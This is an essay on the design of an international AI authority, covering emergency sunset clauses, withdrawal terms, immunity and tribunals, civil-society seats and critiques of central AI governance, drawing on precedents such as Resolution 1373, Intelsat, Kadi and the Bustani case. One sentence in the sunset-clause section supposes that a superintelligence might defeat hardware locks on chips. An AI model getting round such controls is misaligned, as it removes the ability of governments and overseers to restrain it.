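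Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority, and later ones need 60%. A council of two that already requires unanimity can't raise its threshold in this way. An AI authority could instead send every extension after the first to all its members, who might have to approve it by 60%. The Director-General could still act within hours, and countries such as Kenya and Norway would have a say in any emergency that lasted longer than two months.

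### An emergency measure with no end date

On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373. It ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven, and it set up a committee to monitor compliance. The Council usually deals with a particular conflict or country, but with this resolution it in effect passed a law for the whole world, without the years of negotiation and ratification that a treaty takes.

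Resolution 1373 had no end date and still binds every state 25 years later. Repealing it would take another Council resolution, and any of the five permanent members could veto the repeal of a power just as they could veto its creation. The MIRI draft is much better in this respect, because a 30-day order ends unless two governments agree to keep it.

UN Security Council Resolution 1373 didn't define terrorism. It probably made it harder for terrorists to move money, but it also gave repressive governments an international obligation to cite when they passed laws broad enough to use against journalists and opponents. A resolution ordering states to suppress "dangerous AI research" could likewise help a government imprison a troublesome computer scientist by defining the term loosely enough.

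After an AI catastrophe, the UN Security Council might well pass an emergency resolution on AI before states agree on any treaty, since a resolution needs only nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto. Governments could agree now that any such resolution should lapse after, say, six months unless the Council renews it. The Council already sets end dates for peacekeeping missions. It also set one for the expert staff it created in 2004 to support its counter-terrorism committee, and has repeatedly renewed their mandate. An end date therefore doesn't guarantee that a measure will end, but the Council must vote again to keep it.

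### When the date arrives

A sunset clause can apply to the whole authority as well as to a single order. Forethought's plan for a joint AI project depends heavily on this idea. Its draft treaty is interim, and members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner.

The treaty defines AGI narrowly, as a system that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. A system that could design weapons but not cheaply clean a hotel room might not qualify, so the five years might start long after the project had become dangerous. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. The treaty doesn't specify who appoints the committee, and the appointment isn't on its list of major decisions, so the United States could presumably choose the experts with its 52% of the votes. It could also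 block any new arrangement that needed a two-thirds majority. The treaty doesn't specify what happens if the members miss the deadline.

Intelsat's history shows how delay can benefit members who prefer the interim terms. Under the 1964 treaty, contained in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), a committee had to report on permanent arrangements by the start of 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference within three months. Members were to aim to have the new terms in force by 1 January 1970, but the interim terms would continue until the new ones replaced them.

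The first steps went to plan, with a report in December 1968 and a conference in February 1969. But negotiators did not agree on a text until May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973, more than three years late. Until then, the United States kept its majority of the votes, and the American company that managed the system kept that role. The company then had a transition period lasting until 1979. According to Forethought, the Americans had wanted the interim period to last as long as possible.

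The Americans eventually gave up control, partly because they needed other countries. Foreign governments had to build ground stations or let American companies build them, and the international body that allocated radio frequencies gave each country one vote. The treaty also stated that every member would have a chance to help shape policy under the permanent terms, so the Americans could not simply offer to continue as before.

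A joint AI project would similarly depend at first on Taiwanese chips and Dutch machines. But Forethought points out that this could change once the United States owns enough chips to develop AGI. Its partners would then have the most influence before the project succeeded and very little by the renegotiation date, the reverse of what happened with Intelsat. Forethought says that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the project might hand power back, but that would be its own choice.

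Some leaders step down when they could stay, but a safeguard shouldn't depend on having such a leader at the right moment. The members could instead renegotiate on fixed calendar dates, starting well before anyone expects AGI to arrive, while the smaller partners still have something to withhold.

The founders could also make expiry automatic. To deter countries from leaving, Scher and colleagues suggest chips with hardware locks that disable them unless several parties keep approving their use. The same locks could serve as a sunset clause. If the chips' licences ran out on the agreed date unless two thirds of the founders renewed them, the project would have to persuade its members to let it continue. A superintelligence might be able to defeat the locks, and a few members could threaten a shutdown to extract favours. Still, the locks would be better than a promise alone, which could simply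 be ignored.

Urgency could drastically shorten the time for negotiation. Another note in Forethought's series proposes that, once AI crosses defined thresholds, the United States pause frontier development for one month and convene other countries to draft treaties. Intelsat's interim terms took two years to negotiate, and its permanent terms took four. A month might be enough for governments to sign a text they had already prepared, but it would hardly be enough to design an institution.

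### Should an inspectorate expire?

The MIRI draft has no expiry date. The council would invite all members to a review conference every three years, but members could only recommend amendments, which the two founders could ignore. Guerreschi's group would require periodic constitutional conventions, which sounds stronger, but it doesn't say how often they would meet or who could call one.

A fixed end date for an inspectorate would be risky, because the danger would not end on the same day and a government that knew when the limits would lapse could prepare for a race. Something similar happened with the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. The Security Council resolution behind it was due to end in October 2025. Weeks before that, Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the resolution to restore UN sanctions while they still could, and Russia and China disputed their right to do it.

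But members lose leverage when they give up a treaty's end date. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Until then, countries without nuclear weapons could make an extension depend on progress towards disarmament. Afterwards they could complain at the review conferences held every five years, but the treaty would continue whatever the nuclear powers did.

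A compromise would be to keep the inspectorate and its register of chips in place indefinitely, but let the most intrusive powers, such as the research ban and the interviews of scientists, expire every few years unless most members voted to renew them. If a vote failed, inspectors would still know where the large clusters were, so a lapse would be much less dangerous than the end of the whole agreement.

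### Leaving

A right to leave protects a country even if every other safeguard fails. It could also defeat the authority's purpose, since a ban on superintelligence is of little use if a country can give notice, leave and build it.

The MIRI draft allows a member to withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, wording common in arms-control treaties. The member must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must hand over its large AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips to an owner or site that the council approves, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it could be attacked like any other non-member. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties.

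If Kenya exercised its right to leave the organisation, the Nairobi company would lose the use of its 256 chips, and the country could not buy replacements from members. Kenya would be free of the council's authority over its other affairs, but it would still be subject to the ban and would have less freedom to develop AI than it had as a member.

The terms would be much harder to apply to a founder. If the United States withdrew, it would have to surrender its data centres under the supervision of a council whose only other original member is China, which no American president is likely to do. An American withdrawal would probably end the agreement instead, as happened with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. That treaty also had no end date, but the United States left in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia later stopped observing its limits too. The exit terms would therefore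 bind the countries least able to build superintelligence.

### North Korea's exit

North Korea is the only country to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It first gave notice in March 1993, after the IAEA demanded a special inspection, and suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed it had to wait only the one remaining day, not the three months the treaty requires. Other members never agreed on whether this was legal. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the Security Council responded with sanctions, which did not stop the programme.

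The Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't require North Korea to give up what it had built as a member. The MIRI draft tries to close that gap by having equipment removed before a withdrawal takes effect. This is probably its most useful improvement, because an AI project could move much faster than North Korea, which took nearly four years to go from withdrawal to a nuclear test. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. A year's notice would therefore give other countries time to react only if inspectors stayed and the chips were being removed during that year.

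A government that felt threatened might not wait out the year, and other countries might attack before it ended. The draft permits attacks when there is credible evidence that a country "imminently intends" to build superintelligence, and a nervous rival could treat a withdrawal notice as such evidence. Suppose Brazil gave notice because the two founders were using inspections to help their own companies. It would have to persuade them that its reasons were political while they decided whether to bomb its data centres. The draft should at least state that giving notice is not evidence of an intention to build superintelligence.

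Forethought's draft treaty for a joint project has no withdrawal clause, but its technical safeguards might still give members a kind of exit. Unlocking the model's weights takes six of the nine founders, so if four left and kept their parts, the other five could not unlock them. As long as nobody already had an unlocked copy, leaving would put real pressure on a project that was turning against its members. Under Intelsat's interim terms, by contrast, a country could leave on three months' notice and the satellites would keep operating without it.

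For an inspectorate, the best solution may be to let countries leave the institution while continuing to accept inspections from another body. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it allows IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Britain left Euratom, the European body that had inspected its civil nuclear plants, in 2020, but inspections continued under a domestic system and new agreements with the IAEA. A country that no longer trusted a global AI authority could similarly ask a group of other states to check its data centres against the same limits. The founders would have to accept that group's findings, which they might refuse to do, and a second team of inspectors would cost money. But the authority would have to treat its members well enough to keep them, and a country could leave over a dispute with its officials without starting a race to superintelligence.

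## Courts, rights and a voice for communities and citizens

A country can leave an authority that treats it badly, but a researcher or company can't. Treaties bind states and often give individuals no way to complain. If inspectors wrongly shut down the Nairobi company's cluster, Kenya could take up the case, or it could decide not to risk a quarrel with the United States and China over one company.

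### Nobody to sue

The company might sue the authority in a Kenyan court, but it would probably fail, because international organisations usually have immunity from national courts. Taylor (2015), in *Shifting Demands in International Institutional Law*, explains that the UN has had absolute immunity since 1946 so that it can do its work properly. AI inspectors would need some such protection, because otherwise a government with a secret data centre could have its courts jail them or seize their notes.

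In Haiti, immunity kept victims from suing the UN over a cholera outbreak that killed about 10,000 people after its peacekeepers introduced the disease in 2010. In return for its immunity, the UN has a duty to offer people with private claims another way to settle them, according to *'Jistis ak Reparasyon pou Tout Viktim Kolera MINUSTAH'* (2015). But it told the victims that it could not receive their claims. *Access to Justice for Victims of Cholera in Haiti* quotes Bruce Rashkow, who had handled claims against the UN for about ten years and couldn't remember it ever giving that answer. The victims sued in the United States in 2013. Their lawyers at IJDH, a human rights group, report that an appeals court upheld the UN's immunity in August 2016. The UN eventually apologised, but accepted only a moral duty to the victims, not a legal one, as *The UN's liability for civilian harms* (2017)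 points out.

The founders of an AI authority could give it narrower immunity. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that lends to companies, had no more immunity in American courts than a foreign government, which people can sue over some commercial activities. The Indian villagers who brought the case still lost, because most of the conduct they complained about happened outside the United States. An AI treaty could protect inspectors and their papers while letting owners bring claims for damaged or wrongly seized property to a named tribunal.

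### The Kadi case

People can also challenge the government that carries out an international order. Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, did this after the UN Security Council ordered every state to freeze the money of Osama bin Laden's associates. A committee of all the Council's members decided who counted as an associate. According to the judgment reprinted in NYU Law School's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2008* (2008), it added Kadi to its list on 17 October 2001, five weeks after the September 11 attacks. Two days later the EU added him to its own list. Nobody showed him any evidence or gave him a hearing.

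Kadi sued in the EU's courts. In 2005 the lower court rejected his case because EU countries have to obey the Security Council and because the UN Charter takes priority over other treaties. The higher court reversed this in September 2008. It said it was reviewing only the EU's regulation, not the UN resolution behind it, and found that the EU had violated Kadi's rights to be heard, to have a court review the decision, and to property.

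The judges accepted that the EU could freeze the money without warning, since a warning would have let him move it. But as the Court of Justice of the European Communities explains in *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation* (2008), the EU had to give him its reasons as soon as possible afterwards and a real chance to answer them. The court left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its mistakes.

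The EU sent Kadi the UN committee's summary of its reasons, considered his reply, and kept him on its list. He sued again and won a final judgment in July 2013. The court thought most of the reasons were detailed enough for him to answer, but no one had produced evidence for them. The European Commission had only the UN's summary, according to European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013). The UN had already taken him off its own list in 2012, after about eleven years.

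The final judgment also dealt with secret evidence, which an AI authority would often have. *The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court's 'Kadi II' judgment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2013) describes the rules. The government has to prove its case, and it can't withhold evidence from the judges merely because it is confidential. If it does withhold evidence, they decide without it. The judges also decide whether keeping evidence secret from the person concerned is justified. If it is, they may let the person see a summary, and they have to consider how far they can trust evidence that the person could not answer.

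### The Ombudsperson

Kadi's victory meant that European countries might stop carrying out the Security Council's orders. *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2026) traces the reforms that followed. In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson, who interviews people on the terrorism list, gathers information from governments, and recommends whether to remove them. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone takes effect unless all fifteen Council members vote to keep the name, which they have never done. A member can also refer a case to the full Council.

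Of the 102 requests that had been through the Ombudsperson's whole process, 71 succeeded (Malanjum, 2024, *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*). That suggests the original listings were often weak, although people with good cases are more likely to apply, and some may have cut their links with terrorists after the UN listed them. The most recent successful request took 14 months.

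Malanjum looks only at whether there is good reason to keep a name on the list now, and doesn't review the original decision. The UN may therefore never admit that it listed someone by mistake, and the office can't award compensation. Malanjum says the office still lacks full autonomy within the UN's Secretariat. The office's mandate runs out in June 2027 unless the Council renews it.

Its biggest limitation is that it covers only one list. In 2025, 536 of the UN's 879 listings, or 61%, came under other sanctions, such as those on Libya and North Korea. People on those other lists can apply to a contact office called the Focal Point. The Council gave it a larger role in July 2024 but still doesn't let it recommend removal. When Biersteker and van den Herik wrote, nobody had yet taken up the new post, largely because the permanent members disagreed about the appointment.

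All thirteen court challenges to UN listings that concluded after 2017 came from people whose cases the Ombudsperson could not review. Even a seriously flawed review body seems to keep people out of court. An AI authority would itself benefit from setting one up, because its limits would stop working across Europe if European judges kept annulling its orders.

### What a researcher or a firm would need

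If the authority barred a doctoral student in Toronto from working on a new training method, the ban could take effect immediately, but the authority should tell the student why within a few days. Explaining a ban can be dangerous in this field because it may confirm that the method works. But the student already knows the method, so the authority would have less to hide than the UN claimed to have in Kadi's case. A closed hearing would usually be enough. Where the order relied on intelligence about a secret project, judges could follow the 2013 rules.

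The judge would need to be independent of the council and able to make binding decisions. The Ombudsperson can work without binding powers because overruling a recommendation requires agreement among fifteen governments, several of them rivals, and they are unlikely to agree. The MIRI draft's council has two members, so the same rule would let the United States and China overrule the judge whenever they agreed.

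National courts could serve as a backup. In 1986 Germany's constitutional court said it would not review European law as long as Europe's own courts protected basic rights about as well as it did. National judges could likewise agree not to review the AI authority's decisions as long as its tribunal protected basic rights to a similar standard, which would avoid dozens of conflicting rulings. This would do little for someone in a country whose judges obey the government, so people should be able to bring cases to the tribunal without their government's permission.

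Compensation matters more for chips than it did for Kadi's money, because chips lose value quickly. If the Nairobi company's $8 million of chips lost 30% of their value each year, they would be worth about $5.3 million after 14 months, the length of the Ombudsperson's latest successful case, and about $160,000 after eleven years, the length of Kadi's. Returning them that late would do little for the company. If the authority had to pay for the loss out of its own budget, it would also have a reason to check its evidence before seizing anything.

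Biersteker and van den Herik note that private firms may go on treating people as a risk after the UN has removed them from a list. A researcher once suspected by the authority of helping to build superintelligence might likewise have trouble finding a job, so the authority should publish the decision that cleared them, if they want it to.

### The removal of José Bustani

These protections also depend on officials who can resist pressure from powerful members. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first Director-General of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, in 1997. The OPCW's members renewed his term by acclamation in 2000, but in February 2002 the United States asked him to resign, accusing him of poor financial management and a lack of transparency, among other things. Bustani has said the United States really wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into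 the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have meant inspections there while the United States prepared for war.

The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* records the votes. On 21 March the OPCW's Executive Council voted 17 to 5, with 18 abstentions, for a motion asking Bustani to step down, well short of the two thirds it needed. The United States then called a special session of all the members, who dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Slightly fewer than half of those present voted to remove him. Bustani told the tribunal that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed.

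The tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international organisations, ruled in Bustani's favour. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision that the tribunal had no power to review. The judges replied that if members could dismiss the head of an organisation at will, its officials would be open to political pressure. They said grave misconduct might justify removal, but only after a fair procedure before an impartial body. They awarded him his pay up to May 2005 and €50,000 in moral damages.

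By the time of the ruling, in July 2003, the OPCW had a new Director-General and the United States had invaded Iraq. Bustani hadn't asked for his job back. The OPCW had to pay, not the country that had pushed for his removal, so the ruling probably did little to deter other powerful members from doing the same.

Bustani could go to a tribunal because he was an employee. Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, reports that the same tribunal recently ordered the World Trade Organization to compensate two former deputy heads. An AI authority set up in the usual way would likewise let a sacked inspector take a case to a judge, but a company that the inspector had shut down could not do so.

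The head of an AI authority would have far more power than Bustani did, so making that person very hard to remove would be dangerous. But the founders could add some protection for the Director-General to the MIRI draft and still let the council recall him or her early. For instance, the council could suspend a Director-General immediately for up to 60 days, with a deputy in charge, but dismiss him or her only after a hearing. Members could also pay their contributions several years in advance, which would weaken any threat to withhold money.

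### Who gets a seat

A tribunal helps people only after the authority's actions have affected them, so people who want to influence the rules need a say much earlier. When the AI for Good Global Commission started in July 2026 without anyone from civil society or universities, 37 organisations and 11 individuals objected in ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026). They complained that international AI bodies too often invite such groups only to observe, or to comment once the priorities are settled. They asked for independent members on the Commission and a regular way to contribute to its work.

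One of the signatories, Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, told Stokel-Walker that groups working with vulnerable people are the quickest to hear from people harmed by AI. This is a practical as well as a moral argument for giving such groups a voice, since a body can't correct failures until it hears about them.

Governments had already promised better in the Global Digital Compact. A civil-society letter from Derechos Digitales (2026) quotes its commitment to "the meaningful participation of all stakeholders". Suitable people were also available. Global Network Initiative's *Report Launch* (2026) records that 180 officials, campaigners, academics and industry representatives met in Geneva on 8 July to discuss AI governance. In *About the Commission*, the AI for Good Global Commission calls itself a multistakeholder group and says more members will join, but it describes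 those it brings together as leaders from government, business and international institutions.

It is unclear who should fill seats reserved for civil society, because nobody elected these groups and they disagree with one another. Two networks from Africa, Asia and Latin America think AI development has strengthened "neocolonial" structures, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*. A digital-rights group in Washington might focus on privacy instead.

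In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), the legal researcher Jianyun Huang proposes a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, building on a Chinese proposal of July 2025. It would have an advisory council in which affected communities, technology developers and member states had an equal voice. Huang's model is the International Labour Organization (ILO), which gives governments more weight because each country sends two delegates from its government, one from its employers and one from its workers. Each ILO delegate votes independently and can oppose their own government on a labour treaty, whereas Huang's council could only advise. It is also unclear why AI companies should have as much say as everyone their products affect.

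Citizens' assemblies pick people at random, so nobody has to choose between organisations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a judge heard evidence on abortion over several weekends and recommended legalising it, and in 2018 voters agreed. In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people, chosen by lottery from around the world, discussed climate change, but governments had no obligation to respond. An AI assembly could meet every few years to consider whether the research ban still did more good than harm. Its members would have no career in the authority to protect, and the council could be required to answer them in public or put their recommendation to a vote.

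A lottery would represent large populations well but could miss small ones. There are perhaps 80,000 Sámi among more than 8 billion people, so an assembly of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of including even one. An elected world parliament would have a similar problem, since each of 700 members would represent nearly 12 million people. In many countries, the government would also decide who could stand. The European Parliament started with members drawn from national parliaments and held its first direct elections only in 1979. An AI authority could start the same way, which would at least bring in some opposition politicians.

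### Communities their governments ignore

The Sámi are better placed than most minorities, because they elect their own parliaments in Norway, Sweden and Finland. They also have a seat at the Arctic Council, where eight states must consult six Indigenous organisations but don't give them a vote. An AI authority could adopt the same duty to consult, and perhaps let such organisations delay a decision about their peoples' language or culture until the authority had heard them.

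This would be much harder for the Uyghurs, whose government would oppose any independent group that claimed to speak for them. Governments already use UN procedures to keep critics out. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waited about fifteen years for UN accreditation, mainly because India kept asking questions about its application. If governments controlled accreditation at an AI authority, the communities that most needed a seat would be the least likely to get one. An independent panel could decide instead and accept anonymous evidence from people at risk. Uyghur exiles might still lose touch with people at home, but hearing from the exiles is better than relying on Beijing's account alone.

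### One constitution for many cultures

Some developers train their AI to follow a constitution, a written set of principles for how it should behave. If a joint AI project supplied the whole world, its constitution would affect how its AI answered a teenager in Texas, Tehran or Tromsø who asked about leaving their religion, and no answer would seem neutral in all three places. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) quotes the panel's warning that countries using foreign models may lose control over their "standards, safeguards and local fit". One global project could cause the same problem for nearly everyone.

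People agree about some things. In the Moral Machine experiment, published in 2018, people from around the world made about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Most preferred to save humans over animals and more people over fewer. But the preference for saving the young over the old was much weaker in many East Asian countries than in Western ones. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI. The participants agreed on most of the principles, but the project didn't include people living in other countries.

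A short common core with local additions therefore seems more promising than one complete constitution. For example, the core could forbid help with biological weapons, while a Sámi community decided whether a model might reproduce certain yoiks, songs that traditionally belong to the person they describe. An inspectorate would have a considerable advantage over a joint project because it would need only the core, having no reason to check what an AI tells a teenager about religion.

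Governments could abuse the local part. Iran might make its version refuse to discuss women's rights and call this respect for culture. To prevent that, the core could require an AI to say when it is withholding something and let people choose another community's version. A model could also follow a community's rules faithfully and still contain very little information about its people. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* notes that the 2.2 billion people who are offline are largely absent from the data used to build AI.

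### Speed

Appeals and added voices slow down a body that its founders want to be fast. If a company could delay a stop order by appealing, a training run that needed only a few hours would finish before the order took effect. Large companies also have better lawyers than students do, and would be more likely to use appeals as a tactic. The Ombudsperson's latest successful case took 14 months. At the rates of progress discussed earlier, the compute needed for a given capability would fall in that time to between a quarter and an eighth of its initial level.

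An appeal doesn't have to suspend the order. The judges in Kadi's case accepted that his assets could be frozen before he was heard. An AI authority could likewise pause a training run, seal a room of chips or hold back a paper straight away, and then hear the owner or author within weeks. If the authority was wrong, it could compensate them for the lost time. It could also certify the date of a researcher's discovery, so that nobody else got the credit during the delay.

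Other measures can't be undone, so a judge should approve them first. These include destroying chips, searching a home, and showing a company's code to inspectors from a rival country. Courts already keep judges on call for urgent search warrants, so getting approval might add only a few hours. It would almost always be worth waiting that long before attacking a data centre so that someone independent can check the evidence.

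Winning in court after the fact may also achieve little. In 2021 Norway's Supreme Court ruled that the licences for wind farms on the Fosen peninsula violated the right of Sámi reindeer herders to practise their culture. The turbines were already running, and they kept running while the herders negotiated the settlements they reached in 2023 and 2024. An authority that had already shut down a laboratory would have just as little reason to resolve the dispute quickly. Its orders could therefore lapse automatically unless a judge confirmed them within, say, 30 days, so that the authority would lose more from a delay than the laboratory would.

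Representation needn't delay emergency action. A citizens' assembly shouldn't make urgent decisions, such as whether to stop a training run immediately, but it could help decide what counts as banned research, a decision that can take months, and examine emergency orders afterwards.

Including more voices could cause the most delay during the founding negotiations. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, told the Geneva summit that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". Adding hundreds of organisations would be unlikely to make it easier. A small group of governments could negotiate the first treaty, provided the treaty already included the tribunal and the seats for others. Leaving these until later would be risky. The Security Council, for example, began listing individuals in 2000 but created the Ombudsperson only at the end of 2009, more than a year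 after Kadi first won in court.

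## The case against a central authority, and the alternatives

Some critics would reject even an authority with good courts and fair votes. The most powerful is the US government. The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI compute, so its refusal could block such an authority for now, but its arguments still deserve an answer.

### Local rules and American technology

Kratsios put the American case to the Security Council on 24 September 2025, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*. Axios (2025) quotes him rejecting all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI".

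He gave his reasons in New Delhi the following February, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argued that AI governance "must be local" because different peoples have different needs. He said that rules about speculative risks protect established companies from competitors and keep poorer countries out of the AI economy, and that central control in the name of safety makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny.

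The harm done by delay is the strongest part of this case. Kratsios compares AI with nuclear power, a source of abundance that he thinks the world abandoned for decades out of fear. Even Amodei, who wants AI to advance more slowly, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. An authority that delayed medical research by a few years could cause more deaths than many of the accidents it prevented would have.

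The argument for local rules works well for local problems. Kenya can decide for itself whether its schools may use chatbots. But its own laws can't keep out a virus that someone abroad designed with AI. To guard against that, Kenya needs some influence over other countries' rules, and they will want the same influence over Kenya's.

Common rules can also help an industry. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* points out that aviation has grown to 5 billion passengers a year under shared international rules. It also notes that the International Chamber of Commerce says differing national AI standards raise companies' costs. This is a good argument for common standards, but it wouldn't justify a ban on research.

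Kratsios told his audience that they could also gain independence by buying American chips and models and running them at home. "They build it; it's yours," he said. Owning a system is better than renting it, but Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* notes that Washington restricts exports of advanced chips and foreign access to the most powerful models. A country that depends on American technology is already subject to a foreign authority over AI in which it has no vote.

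Trump was blunter at the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and compared warnings about it to failed predictions about global warming, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. Al-Monitor's *Trump at UN* (2026) reports his view that American law enforcement could rein in the industry if necessary. That may be true of American companies, but American law enforcement can't shut down a laboratory in China.

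The companies he promised to protect were asking for oversight. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reported that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman were heading to the UN to request it. A sceptic could reply that leading companies often welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford, which is what Kratsios had warned about.

The American refusal has exceptions. In his 2025 speech to the UN General Assembly, Trump proposed using AI to verify the ban on biological weapons and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role, according to dwkcommentaries' *President Trump Addresses the United Nations*. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the government was discussing joint responses to cyberattacks and deepfakes with other countries but had not decided anything, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value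 coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). So Washington might accept a narrow arrangement with a clear purpose. But in 2025 the United States opposed even a non-binding UN resolution on military AI, partly because it thought the resolution might lead to central control.

### A state that stops science

Thiel gave four lectures on the Antichrist, ending in San Francisco in September 2025. His argument against a world government doesn't depend on the theology. People rarely give up their independence for a promised benefit, but they may do so out of fear. That year, he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that a would-be world ruler would talk constantly about existential risk. A state created to stop dangerous science would have to reach every laboratory on Earth, and there would always be another discovery to fear. Everyone would live under a government they couldn't escape,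 without the progress that might have improved their lives.

The argument gives a plausible reason why safeguards might fail. Frightened people want protection quickly and may not insist on a tribunal or an expiry date, and the Security Council's 2001 resolution on terrorism had neither.

However, Thiel's argument is about a world state that suppresses science in general. An agreement on large training runs would leave nearly all of physics, medicine and engineering alone, so anyone applying his argument to it would have to show how it would lead to such a state. The argument also assumes that a tyranny would suppress technology, when it could just as easily use technology to control people. If so, slowing AI down might postpone both the tyranny Thiel fears and the disaster his opponents fear.

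Thiel partly concedes a related point. The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror* quotes him calling the United States the natural candidate both to become the one-world state and to resist it, since any power strong enough to hold back a world tyranny could become one. Miotti wants a coalition of strong countries to enforce a ban on superintelligence, and that coalition could become a tyranny for the same reason.

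The UnPopulist also accuses Thiel of serving his own interests. He co-founded Palantir, which sells surveillance and data-analysis tools to governments, and he would profit from weak regulation. He was an early backer of DeepMind and OpenAI. He was once a major donor to MIRI, though he now says its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is among the people bringing the world state closer. These interests are a reason to check his argument carefully, but Caplan, who had no AI company to protect, reached a similar conclusion in 2008.

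The most centralised arrangement might not be the most intrusive for ordinary people. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue that an international organisation with a monopoly on advanced AI could use less invasive monitoring than other arrangements would need, though it might reduce national sovereignty. That exchange might be acceptable to citizens who care mostly about privacy, but probably not to those who fear what the monopoly could do later.

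### Slow, brittle or weak

An authority could also be bad at its job. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp looked at the history of other international regimes and found that a central body has more political power and avoids duplicated work, but can be slow and brittle. It also struggles to attract members while imposing strict rules on them.

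Climate agreements show this last problem. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target, and nearly every country joined. An AI authority can't easily give countries the same choice, because a country might set a very high limit on dangerous training runs.

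The World Trade Organization's appeals body shows how brittle a central institution can be. More than 160 members relied on it, but the United States disabled it by blocking the appointment of new judges until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear cases. Because there was room for a second institution, the EU, China and others could set up a substitute among themselves, which helped repair the damage.

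Cihon and colleagues think a central body could be beneficial if it were well designed and covered a coherent set of issues, but that being locked into an inadequate structure might be worse than fragmentation. An inspectorate for large training runs would at least have a coherent remit, while a federal organisation that wrote the rules, enforced them and built its own AI would have a much less coherent one.

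Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent for failure. It counts five recognised nuclear powers when the treaty was ratified and four more countries that have acquired weapons since, and it argues that American military guarantees did far more than the treaty to dissuade others. The count is a little unfair, since Israel probably had a weapon before the treaty opened for signature. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so North Korea is the only one of the four that built a bomb after joining. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. American guarantees deserve some of the credit, but the treaty probably helped too.

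This record is respectable for nuclear weapons, but it would be terrible for superintelligence if a single failure could kill everyone. The treaty can therefore give quite a lot of comfort to people who fear ordinary misuse, but not much to people who fear that outcome.

Critics can consistently call a central authority both too weak and too strong, because it could be strong against Kenya and weak against the United States. Such an authority would restrict the countries least likely to build superintelligence and leave the most likely ones alone. The alternatives below try to avoid this by giving no single body so much power, although some of them have the same problem.

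### Standards without inspectors

Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, proposed a more modest institution in Foreign Affairs on 3 December 2026 (Trager, 2026). He sees little hope at present of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, but thinks governments could set up a standard-setting body within months through a declaration at a summit.

The body's members would agree on safety standards and write them into national law. The standards might forbid models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety tests, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under close supervision. The body would have no inspectors of its own, but it would certify countries whose laws meet the standards and name those whose laws don't. Members would trade AI technology only with certified countries. The idea builds on Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023), who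 proposed certifying whole jurisdictions and controlling exports of AI hardware to the rest.

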